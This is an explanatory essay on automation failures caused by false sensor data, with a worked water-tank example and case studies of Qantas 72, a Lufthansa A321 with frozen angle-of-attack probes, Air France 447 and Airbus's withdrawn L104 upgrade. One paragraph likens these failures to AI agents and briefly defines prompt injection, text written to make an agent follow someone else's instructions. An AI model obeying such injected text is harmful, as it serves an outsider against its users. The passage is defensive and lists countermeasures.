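# How engineers respond when automation acts on false data: more automation or more human authority

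## What does it mean for automation to fail on corrupted inputs, and how can designers respond?

Automation is machinery or software that measures some condition, chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding each step. Examples include autopilots, chemical-plant controls, metro train control and newer AI programs that browse the web or edit files for a user. These systems can fail because a part breaks or a programmer made a mistake, but they can also fail even when their decision-making works correctly, because the data they act on are false. Engineers can respond by adding sensors and logic so that false data do less harm, or by giving people back the means and the right to overrule the system. Many repairs do both.

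Suppose a tank supplies cooling water to a factory machine, which draws the level down by 40 centimetres an hour. A float measures the level, and a controller opens the inlet valve when the float reads below 2 metres and closes it when the reading is higher. The float jams at 2.1 metres. The controller closes the valve, which would be correct if the tank were really at 2.1 metres, and keeps it closed. A little over five hours later, the tank is empty and the machine overheats.

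The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes this kind of system as a loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, holds a model of the process it controls. It sends commands to actuators (here the valve) and updates the model from sensors (here the float). Accidents can happen when the model doesn't match the real process, for example because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. The tank controller's whole model is a single number, which travels from the float through the wiring to the controller. Engineers call this path a sensor channel, and a fault anywhere along it can have the same result.

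A *corrupted input* reaches an automated system in a valid form but misstates the world. Its valid form makes the error hard to detect. If the float's cable had snapped, the controller would have received nothing, and even a simple program can raise an alarm when no reading arrives. A false reading of 2.1 metres looks like any other reading. SKYbrary's *SE034* (2022), a page in an online aviation-safety reference, makes a similar distinction for new airliner cockpits. It attributes invalid data to an internal fault and misleading data to a faulty external sensor, and recommends that displays detect and remove both.

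A working sensor can also produce false data. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch. *Human Says No* recounts that the satellite had misread sunlight on a rare high cloud formation over North Dakota as a missile. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe the report.

### Other ways to empty the tank

Even with a perfect float, the tank could have run dry because of a broken actuator, such as a valve that seized shut while the controller kept signalling it to open, or because a programmer typed "above" for "below". The controller could also have held the water at 2 metres, as its designers specified, when the machine needed 3 in summer.

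The story of the monkey's paw illustrates that last case, a wrong goal. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the story to warn about computers that follow instructions literally, and Sheridan and Nadler (2006) retell it in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*. A father wishes on the paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The harm came from a wish that left out what mattered, not from bad data.

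The distinction determines which repairs can work. A second float helps if the first one jams, but not if the valve seizes or the level was badly chosen. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025), a set of MIT slides on hazard analysis, includes diagrams that mark sensors, feedback, the process model, decision-making and actuators as separate places where a control loop can fail.

The line between a failure of automation and a failure of its inputs is blurry. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* endorses the term "systemic automation failure" for cases in which automation worked as designed but received inaccurate data from another part that had failed. On a narrow view, the automation did not fail at all. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) counters that operators care about what the automation does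 for them, so to them a bad sensor is a failure of the automation. The design is also in question, because somebody decided that one unchecked float could keep the valve shut all night.

### Four responses

The factory's engineers could install more floats. With two, the controller can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which float is wrong. With three, it can use *voting*, which means comparing several sensors or computers and acting on the majority or middle value. If the floats read 2.1, 0.9 and 0.9 metres, the controller acts on 0.9 and opens the valve.

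This is *added automation*, a response that adds sensors, cross-checks, monitoring software or another automatic decision-maker. It works even at night, when nobody is in the building. But the factory has to pay for the floats and their upkeep, and the program becomes longer and harder for the night shift to follow. The system is also exposed to *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent components at once. The three floats are the same make and hang in the same dirty water. If sludge jams two of them at 2.1 metres, the vote rejects the only correct reading. Leveson points out that common-cause failures and poor maintenance can both defeat redundancy. How much a third float helps therefore depends on how independent the three are.

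A simpler option is to add a few lines of code that switch the controller off if the reading stays constant while the machine is drawing water. This is an example of *withdrawal*, in which the automation limits itself or stops when its data are in doubt. But the tank will drain if the valve is left closed, and the floor will flood if it is left open. Unless the designers can find a valve position that is safe for hours, a person has to take over, and may not be ready. Sheridan and Nadler describe a 1994 flight in which ice built up on the wings of an ATR-72, a twin-propeller airliner. Without the crew's knowledge, the autopilot countered a tendency to turn right until it reached its limit and disengaged, as its designers intended. The aircraft rolled sharply, and the surprised crew could not recover it. False data did not cause that crash, but withdrawal relies on the same kind of handover.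 Sheridan and Nadler's list of lessons, drawn from the work of the human-factors researcher Asaf Degani, includes the observation that disengaging automation in an emergency has led to disaster, and so has leaving it engaged.

*Restored authority* means giving people the controls, information, training or right of approval they need to overrule or replace the automation. For the water tank, engineers could instead add a glass gauge, a handwheel on the valve and an alarm in the control room, and tell the night shift that anyone who doubts the float may fill the tank by hand. The hardware is cheap, and most of the expense is staff and training. But an operator might sleep through the alarm, or distrust a float that was right and flood the building.

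Some in the field do not regard this as progress. Igor Cherepinsky, an autonomy engineer, told Breaking Defense that handing off to a human in an emergency is a crutch for programmers. In the same article, the defence analyst Paul Scharre called it unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99 percent of the time "and then leap in". Manual control also has little to offer for some machines. Van Paassen and colleagues give the example of digital controllers for aircraft engines. They see no meaningful way for pilots' direct control to improve safety, because the controllers are so reliable and an engine is so easy to overspeed or overheat.

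The remaining option is *rollback*, which means removing a new function or returning to an earlier version. If the factory installed the controller last month, it can take it out. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow some kind of change, so it is sensible to check the newest part first. But removing the controller also removes its benefits and brings back the old system's faults. A rollback is itself a change and can create new risks. For example, the worker who used to look into the tank every evening may have retired since the controller was installed.

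### The same choices in an airliner and an AI agent

Most modern airliners are fly-by-wire, meaning that computers read the pilot's stick and send electrical commands to the control surfaces. This makes *envelope protection* possible. In its strict form, this software keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, attitude (the tilt of the nose and wings) and angle of attack, even against the pilot's command. *Angle of attack* is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air; if it is too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. On the Airbus A330, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side gets at most 67 degrees of bank, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*. The Boeing 777 has a softer version in which the controls grow heavier near the limit, but the pilot can push through. A cockpit switch also disconnects the 777's primary flight computers.

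The argument for strict limits is strong. Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) reports an 89 percent reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with such protection. The figure comes from a manufacturer, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in other ways too, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to the software. Still, anyone proposing to weaken the protections has to account for the crashes they prevent.

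Airbus builds withdrawal into the same computers through *control laws*, the rules by which the computers turn stick movements into control-surface movements. Normal law has full protection, alternate law has reduced protection and direct law has none. Faults in two of the units that supply air data put the A330 into a form of alternate law, and the failure of all three primary computers puts it into direct law. Airbus says the normal-law protections survive any single system failure. These step-downs depend on the computers detecting a fault. If they accept a false angle-of-attack reading as valid, normal law stays in force with its full power over the pilot, and its stall protection can push the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally.

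An *AI agent* is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or editing files. The web pages, documents and program outputs it reads serve as its sensors, and a page can be wrong as easily as a float can. A page can also contain *prompt injection*, which is text written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. All four of the tank's repairs have counterparts here. A developer can add a second model to screen what the agent reads or does, or program the agent to stop when something looks wrong. The developer can also add a *permission prompt*, which asks a person to approve the next action before it runs, or go back to last month's version.

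### What authority consists of

Putting a human in charge requires at least five things: information, a physical means to override the automation, time, skill and the formal right to decide. If any one is missing, the others may be of little use. The night worker at the tank, for example, needs a gauge that does not depend on the jammed float, a working handwheel, enough time before the water runs out, some idea of how far to open the valve, and a manager who will accept the decision.

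*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy, law and psychology to reach a similar list. By its definition, an effective overseer must have causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. Engineers can easily forget the last two, because a person can have every control over the system and still be exhausted, bored or unwilling.

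In two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false angle-of-attack reading. Van Paassen and colleagues consider what a person watching that signal would have concluded. The reading was high from the start of the flight, while the aircraft accelerated and climbed normally, so the sensible conclusion was that the sensor was faulty. The pilots could not make that comparison because their instruments did not show the signal.

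An operator's physical means of intervening may not work in practice. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does nothing a "pseudo-option", and they note that a split-second chance to override is hardly better. The tank's operator has five hours to act, which makes intervening easier than it would be for a pilot close to the ground.

An operator's skill includes knowing that the machine can be wrong. Cooke reports an experiment by Demir and colleagues (2021) in which teams photographed targets with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. When a display failed, the human members worked around it by passing each other the missing information. When a teammate they believed was an artificial intelligence failed, they repeatedly pressed it to do what they had asked, and often gave up on the target. Some thought they must be at fault because the AI should know better. Practice helps build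 this skill, but automation tends to reduce that practice, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge counted among the "ironies of automation".

A person's formal right to override automation comes in degrees. A scale that Sheridan and Nadler reproduce runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the human. In between are systems that act only if a person approves, systems that allow a limited time for a veto, and systems that act first and inform the person afterwards. Small rules can weaken this right in practice. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand.

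Having a role with no real choice also seems to affect the operator. In the simulated drone task of *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. These results describe how participants felt, not how well they flew, but such feelings are a poor basis for catching the automation's mistakes.

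### The claim to be tested

Critics of automation often say that engineering cultures reflexively respond to automation failures with more automation. In *Making Automation Work*, an article in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive engineer David Woods warns designers against thinking that "a little more technology will solve the problem". Sidney Dekker, a researcher on human error, adds in the same article that when automation confuses people, designers may respond with new features that confuse people further. Both know the field well, but neither gives a count of how often designers respond this way.

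A fair test of the claim that engineers respond with more automation requires checking what changed permanently after each failure and who had final authority afterwards. A case supports the claim if the permanent repair consisted of sensors and code, and the people involved got no new information, controls or training, or got them only until the software was ready. It is evidence against the claim if engineers reduced the automation's power, made it disengage sooner, gave people a switch or a gauge, or removed the function, and kept that change once better software existed.

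Some repairs are hard to classify as more automation or more human authority. A warning that two sensors disagree, for example, adds electronics but also gives the crew new information. The classification depends on who acts on the disagreement. If the computer responds by shutting itself off, the automation has withdrawn; if a pilot uses the warning to decide what to do, people have gained some authority.

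Engineers who repeatedly fix automation with more automation aren't necessarily acting out of habit. Three floats may be the best answer for a tank that nobody watches at night. The pattern shows habit only where engineers passed over a workable human remedy. The profession's advice is also less one-sided than its critics suggest. Sheridan and Nadler, writing for a NASA programme on the future of air traffic control, recommend moving back toward manual control in abnormal situations that higher levels of automation cannot handle.

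## What did Airbus change after flight computers obeyed false angle-of-attack readings?

In 2008 and 2014, flight computers on two Airbus airliners pushed the nose down in normal flight because they had accepted false angle-of-attack readings. Nobody died, but the 2008 incident injured more than a hundred people. Both times, Airbus first gave pilots a written procedure for switching off parts of the air data system as a stopgap. After the 2008 incident, Airbus replaced the procedure with new software. The 2014 incident involved probes that freeze in position, a problem Airbus had already tried to fix once.

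### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. An A330 has three air data inertial reference units. The air data half of each unit calculates airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and the inertial half measures the aircraft's attitude and acceleration. At 12:40 local time, unit 1 began to send spikes, false values lasting less than a second, mixed in with correct ones.

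*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, reconstructs what followed. The autopilot disconnected within two seconds and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded, although nothing else suggested that the aircraft was near either condition. The captain's speed and altitude readings were fluctuating, so he flew by the standby instruments and the first officer's display.

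Two minutes after the fault began, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees below the horizon. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first drop. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. More than 60 passengers had been seated without their seat belts fastened.

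### How one bad unit got past two good ones

For most quantities, the A330's computers used the middle value from the three units. Angle of attack was an exception because probe 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while probes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand probes can be wrong in the same direction, and the middle value would then come from one of them instead of the correct probe on the left.

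Airbus had the computers use the average of the angle-of-attack readings from units 1 and 2, and compare all three units' readings only to catch errors. If a reading strayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, the computers rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. To cover shorter disturbances, they ignored the current readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value. They then accepted the next average without comparing it with anything.

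On Qantas 72, that last step failed as follows:

1. Unit 1 sent a spike. The computers held the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Unit 2 still gave the correct 2.3 degrees, and the average of the two was about 26.
4. The computers treated 26 degrees as the true angle of attack, which would mean a deep stall, and lowered the nose.

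The stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a separate function that counters a nose-up tendency at high speed added 6 more. Airbus reproduced the recorded elevator movement in simulations with a second spike that outlasted the 1.2 seconds by about 0.4 seconds. A worse reading would have done less harm, because if the average had been above 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to alternate law, which has no such stall protection.

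The filter caught almost all the other spikes on that flight. The ATSB found no other case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The spikes probably occurred because the unit's processor labelled the value of one quantity as another. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes altitude data being sent out as angle of attack. A high-energy particle striking a chip could have triggered the error, but the investigators had too little evidence to tell.

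### The faulty filter was an earlier repair

Airbus added the 1.2-second rule to fix a voting problem. It had started with the angle-of-attack logic that regulators certified for the smaller A320 in 1988, which had no such rule. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, probes 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together while probe 1 was right, and the computers rejected unit 1. Airbus redesigned the logic to prevent this, but the redesign introduced the flaw that affected Qantas 72 in 2008.

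Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest time an aircraft could safely fly on an old value while manoeuvring, so the designers made the computers take a fresh reading before starting another holding period. They checked that the new logic could handle a single spike, a sudden jump and a steady drift, but they did not identify the problem that two spikes a certain time apart could cause.

The safety analysts had listed the outcome, a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew", but the only cause they found was two units giving wrong data at the same time, which they estimated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The supplier's analysis of the air data unit did not include repeated spikes, and Airbus had rarely seen more than a few on one flight. The ATSB thought that systematically checking every kind of input, especially when the logic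 changes mode, would probably have exposed the flaw. Regulators were also unlikely to catch it. Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the investigators that they had probably never discussed the change when Airbus made it, because a certifying authority would normally see only the final design.

One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. That was within the limit that regulators set for a "hazardous" failure, one that can seriously injure some of the people on board. But Airbus had aimed for the logic to fail less than once per billion hours, and the estimated rate was about 36 times that, though the estimate is based on a single event.

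### First a switch, then new software

During the two minutes before the first drop, the crew could have prevented it only by switching off the air data half of unit 1. They received no message instructing them to do that. Their screen did show a fault in the unit's inertial half, but the accompanying instruction was to take the captain's attitude and heading data from unit 3.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus changed that instruction to require pilots to switch off both halves of the unit when the inertial fault message appeared. EASA made the procedure mandatory in November. On 27 December 2008, the same fault occurred in a different unit on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the unit's air data half after 28 seconds, and the nose did not drop.

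In September 2006, two years before the accident, the unit that failed on Qantas 72 had sent spikes on the same aircraft. That crew had no procedure and took 30 minutes to switch off the air data half, after noticing an intermittent fault light. By December 2008 the button was the same, but pilots knew when to press it. A crew as quick as the one in December would have prevented the October accident with a minute and a half to spare. However, the December crew was only one crew, at an airline where every A330 pilot must have heard about Qantas 72. The procedure also needed two corrections in its first three months. The inertial half kept sending data even though the December crew had followed the procedure promptly, so Airbus added another switch to the procedure.

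All of Qantas's A330s had interim software by November 2009. It still averaged the readings from units 1 and 2 but dropped the 1.2-second rule. It rejected a unit's air data if the readings oscillated, and suppressed false stall warnings from that unit. EASA certified later versions for all but one A330 and A340 model during 2011, and Airbus planned to cancel the crew procedure once airlines had installed them. Northrop Grumman, which made the air data unit, also modified it so that either half would stop transmitting if that half failed certain internal checks.

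The pilots' new authority was meant to last only until the software was ready. This case supports the claim that engineers answer failures of automation with more automation, but Airbus had a good reason. The crew of Qantas 72 had two minutes because it happened to take that long for spikes to occur 1.2 seconds apart. Another crew might have had five seconds, which is too short for any procedure to work. The software repair also removed a bad rule instead of only adding checks.

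Some of the changes for pilots lasted. Qantas added checklists, and by March 2022 Australia required operators of large aircraft to train crews to recover from sudden upsets. Kevin Sullivan, the captain of Qantas 72, told Flight Safety Australia that nothing in his airline training had helped him that day. When his first full pull on the stick had no effect, he released it and made small inputs, a habit from the US Navy that he doubts most pilots share. Mike Walker, the lead investigator, thinks automatic protections are beneficial and usually work well, and he holds manufacturers responsible for finding the ways those protections can fail. The two views are compatible, but Sullivan's implies spending on simulator time and Walker's implies spending on better design analysis.

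### Two frozen probes and one working probe

On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack probes on a Lufthansa A321 gave wrong readings that agreed, a combination Airbus's analysts had considered very unlikely. The aircraft, registered D-AIDP, was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. It had taken off in rain, according to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. About eight minutes into the flight, at 19,500 feet and an outside temperature of −35°C, probes 1 and 2 froze in position. The computers kept using the two frozen readings, which gave an angle of attack of about 4.5 degrees.

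For several minutes this did no harm. But the angle at which the stall protection starts to act falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By 08:03 the A321 had reached Mach 0.675, and the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen value. On the captain's speed display, the band marking the protected range was climbing unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to gain speed, which is sensible when a wing is really close to stalling, but here the extra speed lowered the threshold further.

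At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, and the protection took over at once. In this mode the stick position sets a target angle of attack, which ranged at that moment from 4.2 degrees with the stick released to 5.8 degrees with it fully back. If the measured angle is above the target, the computers lower the nose to reduce it. The reading from a frozen probe does not fall, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot was disengaged, the captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and brought the aircraft level at 27,000 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* puts the loss of height at about 4,000 feet.

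The outcome could have been worse, because a dive adds speed, which lowers both the upper limit and the lower threshold. If the upper limit falls below the frozen reading, even holding the stick fully back commands a smaller angle than the probes report, and the nose keeps going down. Airbus and EASA later warned airlines about this possibility.

The computers rejected probe 3, the only one still working, at 08:04:54. That was a minute after the protection had begun to act, so the rejection did not start the descent. As long as units 1 and 2 both counted as healthy, the computers used only those two anyway, and unit 3 served for comparison. But the comparison was bound to go wrong. BFU describes it as a check of each reading against the mean of all three. Suppose both frozen probes read *a* and the working probe reads *b*:

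- The mean is (2*a* + *b*)/3.
- Each frozen reading is |*a* − *b*|/3 away from the mean.
- The working reading is 2|*a* − *b*|/3 away, twice as far.

The correct probe crosses the threshold first, wherever it is set. Using the middle value instead of the mean would not help, because the middle value would be one of the frozen readings. The iced probes had outvoted the correct one, just as the sludge-covered floats did in the water tank.

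### Fifty-five minutes to the right button

The aircraft was level only because the captain kept pulling the stick more than halfway back. The autopilots would not engage. The crew confirmed that the airspeed was correct but found no procedure in their handbook that fitted the situation. They reset two flight computers, one after the other, with no effect.

Technicians on the ground had better information, because at 08:11 the aircraft had automatically sent them the angle-of-attack values from all three units, but their first suggestion was wrong. The aircraft's fault display showed a failure message for probe 3, and the technicians advised the crew to look up the three values and, if necessary, switch off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, nothing changed, and they switched it on again. At 08:52 the technicians wrote that probes 1 and 2 might be frozen and that the crew could switch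 off units 1 and 2, although this would put the aircraft in alternate law. Five minutes later they added that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough.

The computers had already rejected unit 3, whose probe was correct, so switching off unit 2 at 08:59 left them with only unit 1. They dropped into alternate law, which was safer here because it turned off the stall protection. The captain could let go of the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The crew flew on to Munich, with one hour to get used to the aircraft's new state, and landed safely.

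### The directives on blocked probes

Airbus and EASA had dealt with blocked probes before. In November 2008 an A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, during functional checks, killing all seven people on board. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the probes, and that water in two of them froze at altitude. The French investigators mainly blamed the pilots' improvised procedures, which left them too busy to notice the jammed probes. In 2012 all the probes on an A330 stuck during a climb, and its stall protection activated as the aircraft gained speed. Airbus's one-in-a-billion figure for two wrong units was based on failure analyses by the makers of the air data units. Those analyses would have been little help in assessing the risk of water freezing in several probes at once,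 which is a common-cause failure.

The repairs after the 2012 incident went back and forth between the crew and the hardware:

| Date | Change | How it was treated |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Pilots of aircraft with cone-shaped probe plates receive a procedure for blocked probes | Interim |
| February 2013 | Airlines must fit flat plates within five months and then delete the procedure | Permanent repair |
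| May 2014 | A330 and A340 operators must correct some of the flat plates | Correction of the repair |
| December 2014 | After the Lufthansa incident, pilots receive a new procedure | Provisional |
| May 2015 | Airlines flying the A320 family must replace the more vulnerable probes | Precaution; the procedure stays |

Investigators suspected that the cone-shaped plates had contributed to the blockage on the A330. EASA had earlier required airlines to install such plates on the A320 family, according to its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2012-0264-E* (2012). EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2014-0103* (2014) reports that a mistake in Airbus's fitting instructions left some of the flat replacement plates slightly wrong, which caused a small error in the angle-of-attack readings. The 1991 filter also caused problems, as did an A320 computer upgrade that EASA and Airbus withdrew in 2025.

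The 2013 order to delete the procedure looks unwise in hindsight. It was based on the assumption that new plates would end the blockages, but the Lufthansa probes froze the following year. The order may explain why the page was missing from that crew's handbook, although BFU does not say whether the aircraft had ever carried the 2012 procedure. Investigators examined all three of the aircraft's probes at the manufacturer and found no dirt, damage or defect that could explain the blockage.

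Airbus sent out the new procedure on 8 December 2014, just over a month after the incident, and said it was working on a final solution. EASA required airlines to put the procedure in their flight manuals before the next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) ordered airlines to replace probe models that seemed more susceptible to bad weather, within 7 months on the A318 and A321 and 22 months on the A319 and A320. This time EASA did not tell airlines to remove the procedure. A 2017 rule from the US Department of Transportation also required new probes, along with heating tests for some of the older ones.

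A better probe makes the data more reliable without reducing the computers' authority. In 2013 a better probe replaced the pilots' procedure, which fits the pattern of human authority as a stopgap. In 2015 pilots kept the procedure along with the better probe, evidently because a second failure had made EASA less willing to rely on hardware alone.

### What a pilot needed to know

The Lufthansa crew recovered by using buttons that had been in the cockpit from the start. Each button switches off a numbered air data unit, and pilots would normally use it when that unit fails. To use the buttons against the stall protection, a pilot has to realize that the protection is pushing the nose down, that it relies on angle-of-attack readings from the air data units, and that switching off enough units puts the computers into alternate law, which does not include the protection. The main display did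 not help much, since it showed the angle of attack only indirectly, as bands on the speed scale, and the fault message identified the wrong probe.

The written procedure removes most of that reasoning. Airbus' *Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0 AOA Blocked* (2012), the first version for the A320 family, lists signs that a pilot can see or feel. One is a nose-down attitude that the crew cannot control even with the stick fully back. Another is a red strip on the speed scale that completely covers the black-and-amber strip in steady flight. The black-and-amber strip may also jump by more than 30 knots in a turn while the autopilot is on. In each case, pilots keep one air data unit on and turn off the other two. They don't have to work out which probes are frozen, because they can turn off any two units. For the signs on the speed scale, the procedure also includes a warning not to increase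 speed, which the Lufthansa co-pilot had reasonably tried to do.

A button marked "stall protection off" would be simpler still. Neither Airbus nor EASA explains in these documents why there isn't one, but two reasons seem likely from the design. A frightened or confused pilot might press it during a real stall, a risk Boeing accepted with the 777's disconnect switch. Designers also rarely provide a control for a situation they consider extremely improbable.

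Airbus told Flight Safety Australia that it is committed to ensuring that flight crews have ultimate control. The Lufthansa A321 crew had it in a narrow sense, because they could have disabled the protection at any time. But the captain had to hold the stick back for nearly an hour before a technician on the ground worked out how to disable it.

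## How did a safety upgrade to the Airbus A320 come to be withdrawn in 2025?

In November 2025, airlines removed a recent software upgrade from about 6,000 Airbus A320-family aircraft because Airbus suspected that the upgrade had helped cause one of them to pitch down in smooth air. The upgrade, called L104, was meant to make it harder for pilots to stall an aircraft that had lost its normal protections. The best-known accident of that kind is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Its flight computers detected that their data were bad and withdrew the normal protections, whereas the computers on Qantas 72 had acted on bad data a few months earlier. The Air France crew then lost control of an aircraft that had been flying normally.

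### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. At 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers dropped from normal law to alternate law, in which the aircraft had no stall protection.

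The crew could have kept the aircraft safe by holding the nose and thrust roughly steady until the probes cleared, which took about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and the pilot kept pulling most of the way down. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

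The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning needed a valid reading. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured airspeed rose and the warning came back. Code7700's *Case Study Air France 447* describes two more sources of confusion. The two pilots' sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. Pilots also learned that an Airbus cannot stall in normal law, the only law they flew in day to day, so they may have carried that belief into alternate law.

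The French investigators made recommendations on all these points in their interim reports and their final report of 2012. They wanted pilots to practise manual flying and stall recovery regularly, including at high altitude. They asked regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of angle of attack and a visual stall warning alongside the audible one, and to review how the warning behaved at very low measured speeds. They also wanted a review of the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that show the pilot where to steer. On flight 447 the bars vanished and reappeared several times, sometimes indicating that the pilots should raise the nose further. The investigators recommended certifying the probes with tests that better matched the ice crystals found at high altitude.

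In August 2009 EASA ordered airlines to remove the probe model used on flight 447 from their A330s and A340s. Over the following decade, regulators in Europe and the United States made training in stalls and upsets compulsory for airline pilots, though how well pilots retain those skills is a separate problem.

### Airbus' optional upgrades

Airbus made many of its own changes through a programme that offers airlines improvements beyond what regulators require. The 2024 edition of Airbus' *Digest of available enhancements* lists those for the A320 family. Several would have been relevant on flight 447, and they pull in different directions:

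| Upgrade | Effect | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Red "STALL" message, and a stall warning that works at any speed | Crew get a warning that is harder to miss and doesn't cut out | Helps the pilot |
| Back-up airspeed | Crew get an estimate when the measured speed is unreliable | Helps the pilot; also feeds the autopilot |
| Autopilot and flight director disengage at a stall warning in alternate or direct law | The automation stops steering near a stall | Withdrawal |
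| Autopilot stays on after air data failures | Crew keep the autopilot in situations where they used to lose it | Adds automation |
| L104: limit on nose-up attitude in alternate law | Computers restrict what the stick can do | Adds automation |
| L104: protections kept after certain failures | Computers keep powers they used to give up | Adds automation |

The estimated airspeed works because a wing at a given angle of attack needs a particular speed to hold up a given weight. In steady flight, lift equals the aircraft's weight *W* times the load factor *n*, which is 1 in level flight and higher in a turn. Solving the standard lift equation for speed gives

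*V* = √(2*nW* / (*ρ* *S* *C*(*α*)))

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *S* the wing area and *C*(*α*) the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack *α*. Nothing in the formula comes from a pitot probe. Airbus had offered a cruder version for years, as coloured bands on the speed scale. That version was usable only below 25,000 feet, 10,000 feet lower than flight 447 was cruising, and pilots had to switch off all three air data units to get it, with no way back. The new version, according to Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, shows a number accurate to within 15 knots. Pilots can turn it off again when the probes recover, and messages on the screen guide them to the units they can trust. Crews evidently need it. In Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), the company reports that the function activates more than once a day across the fleet.

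The estimate is independent of the pitot probes, but it relies on *α* from the angle-of-attack probes, which froze on the Lufthansa A321. If ice blocked both kinds of probe, the crew could see a believable but wrong speed.

Airbus now makes the autopilot disengage sooner when the aircraft is close to a stall, and keeps it engaged longer when sensors fail. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) describes it as a limit of the old system that the autopilot "hands back the control" to the pilots after a sensor failure. The autopilot used to need at least two airspeed sources that agreed. After the upgrade, it can fly with one, or with only the estimated speed. If even that is missing, it can still hold level flight and a heading with the flaps and landing gear retracted, while the autothrust keeps the speed away from its upper and lower limits. Airbus wants to spare crews the shock of suddenly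 losing the autopilot. Flight 447 is a good argument for this, because if such an autopilot had flown the A330 for one more minute, the crew might have had nothing to recover from. But the upgrade removes some handovers without making pilots better at the rest, which will happen when more has failed.

### L104

L104 is a version of the software for the A320's two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. These computers turn commands from the stick or the autopilot into movements of the elevators, which raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons, which bank the aircraft.

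Before L104, an A320 in alternate law had no protection against pitching too far up. L104 limits the nose-up angle while the flaps are retracted. The limit varies with altitude and depends on whether the pilot is holding the stick back or has released it. L104 also keeps the normal-law protections working, though less effectively, if the aircraft loses both yaw dampers (which stop the nose swinging from side to side) or both of the computers that control them.

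Airbus says only that the pitch limit delays a stall. With the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of the flight path. If the nose is 10 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 5 degrees, the angle of attack is 5 degrees. If the nose is 10 degrees up but the aircraft is descending at 30 degrees, the angle of attack is 40 degrees and the wing is stalled. A cap on attitude therefore slows the loss of speed that leads to a stall but doesn't rule the stall out. But the inertial units measure attitude without a probe in the airstream, so ice can't falsify it. That makes attitude a sensible measurement for a mode that an aircraft often enters because its air data are in doubt.

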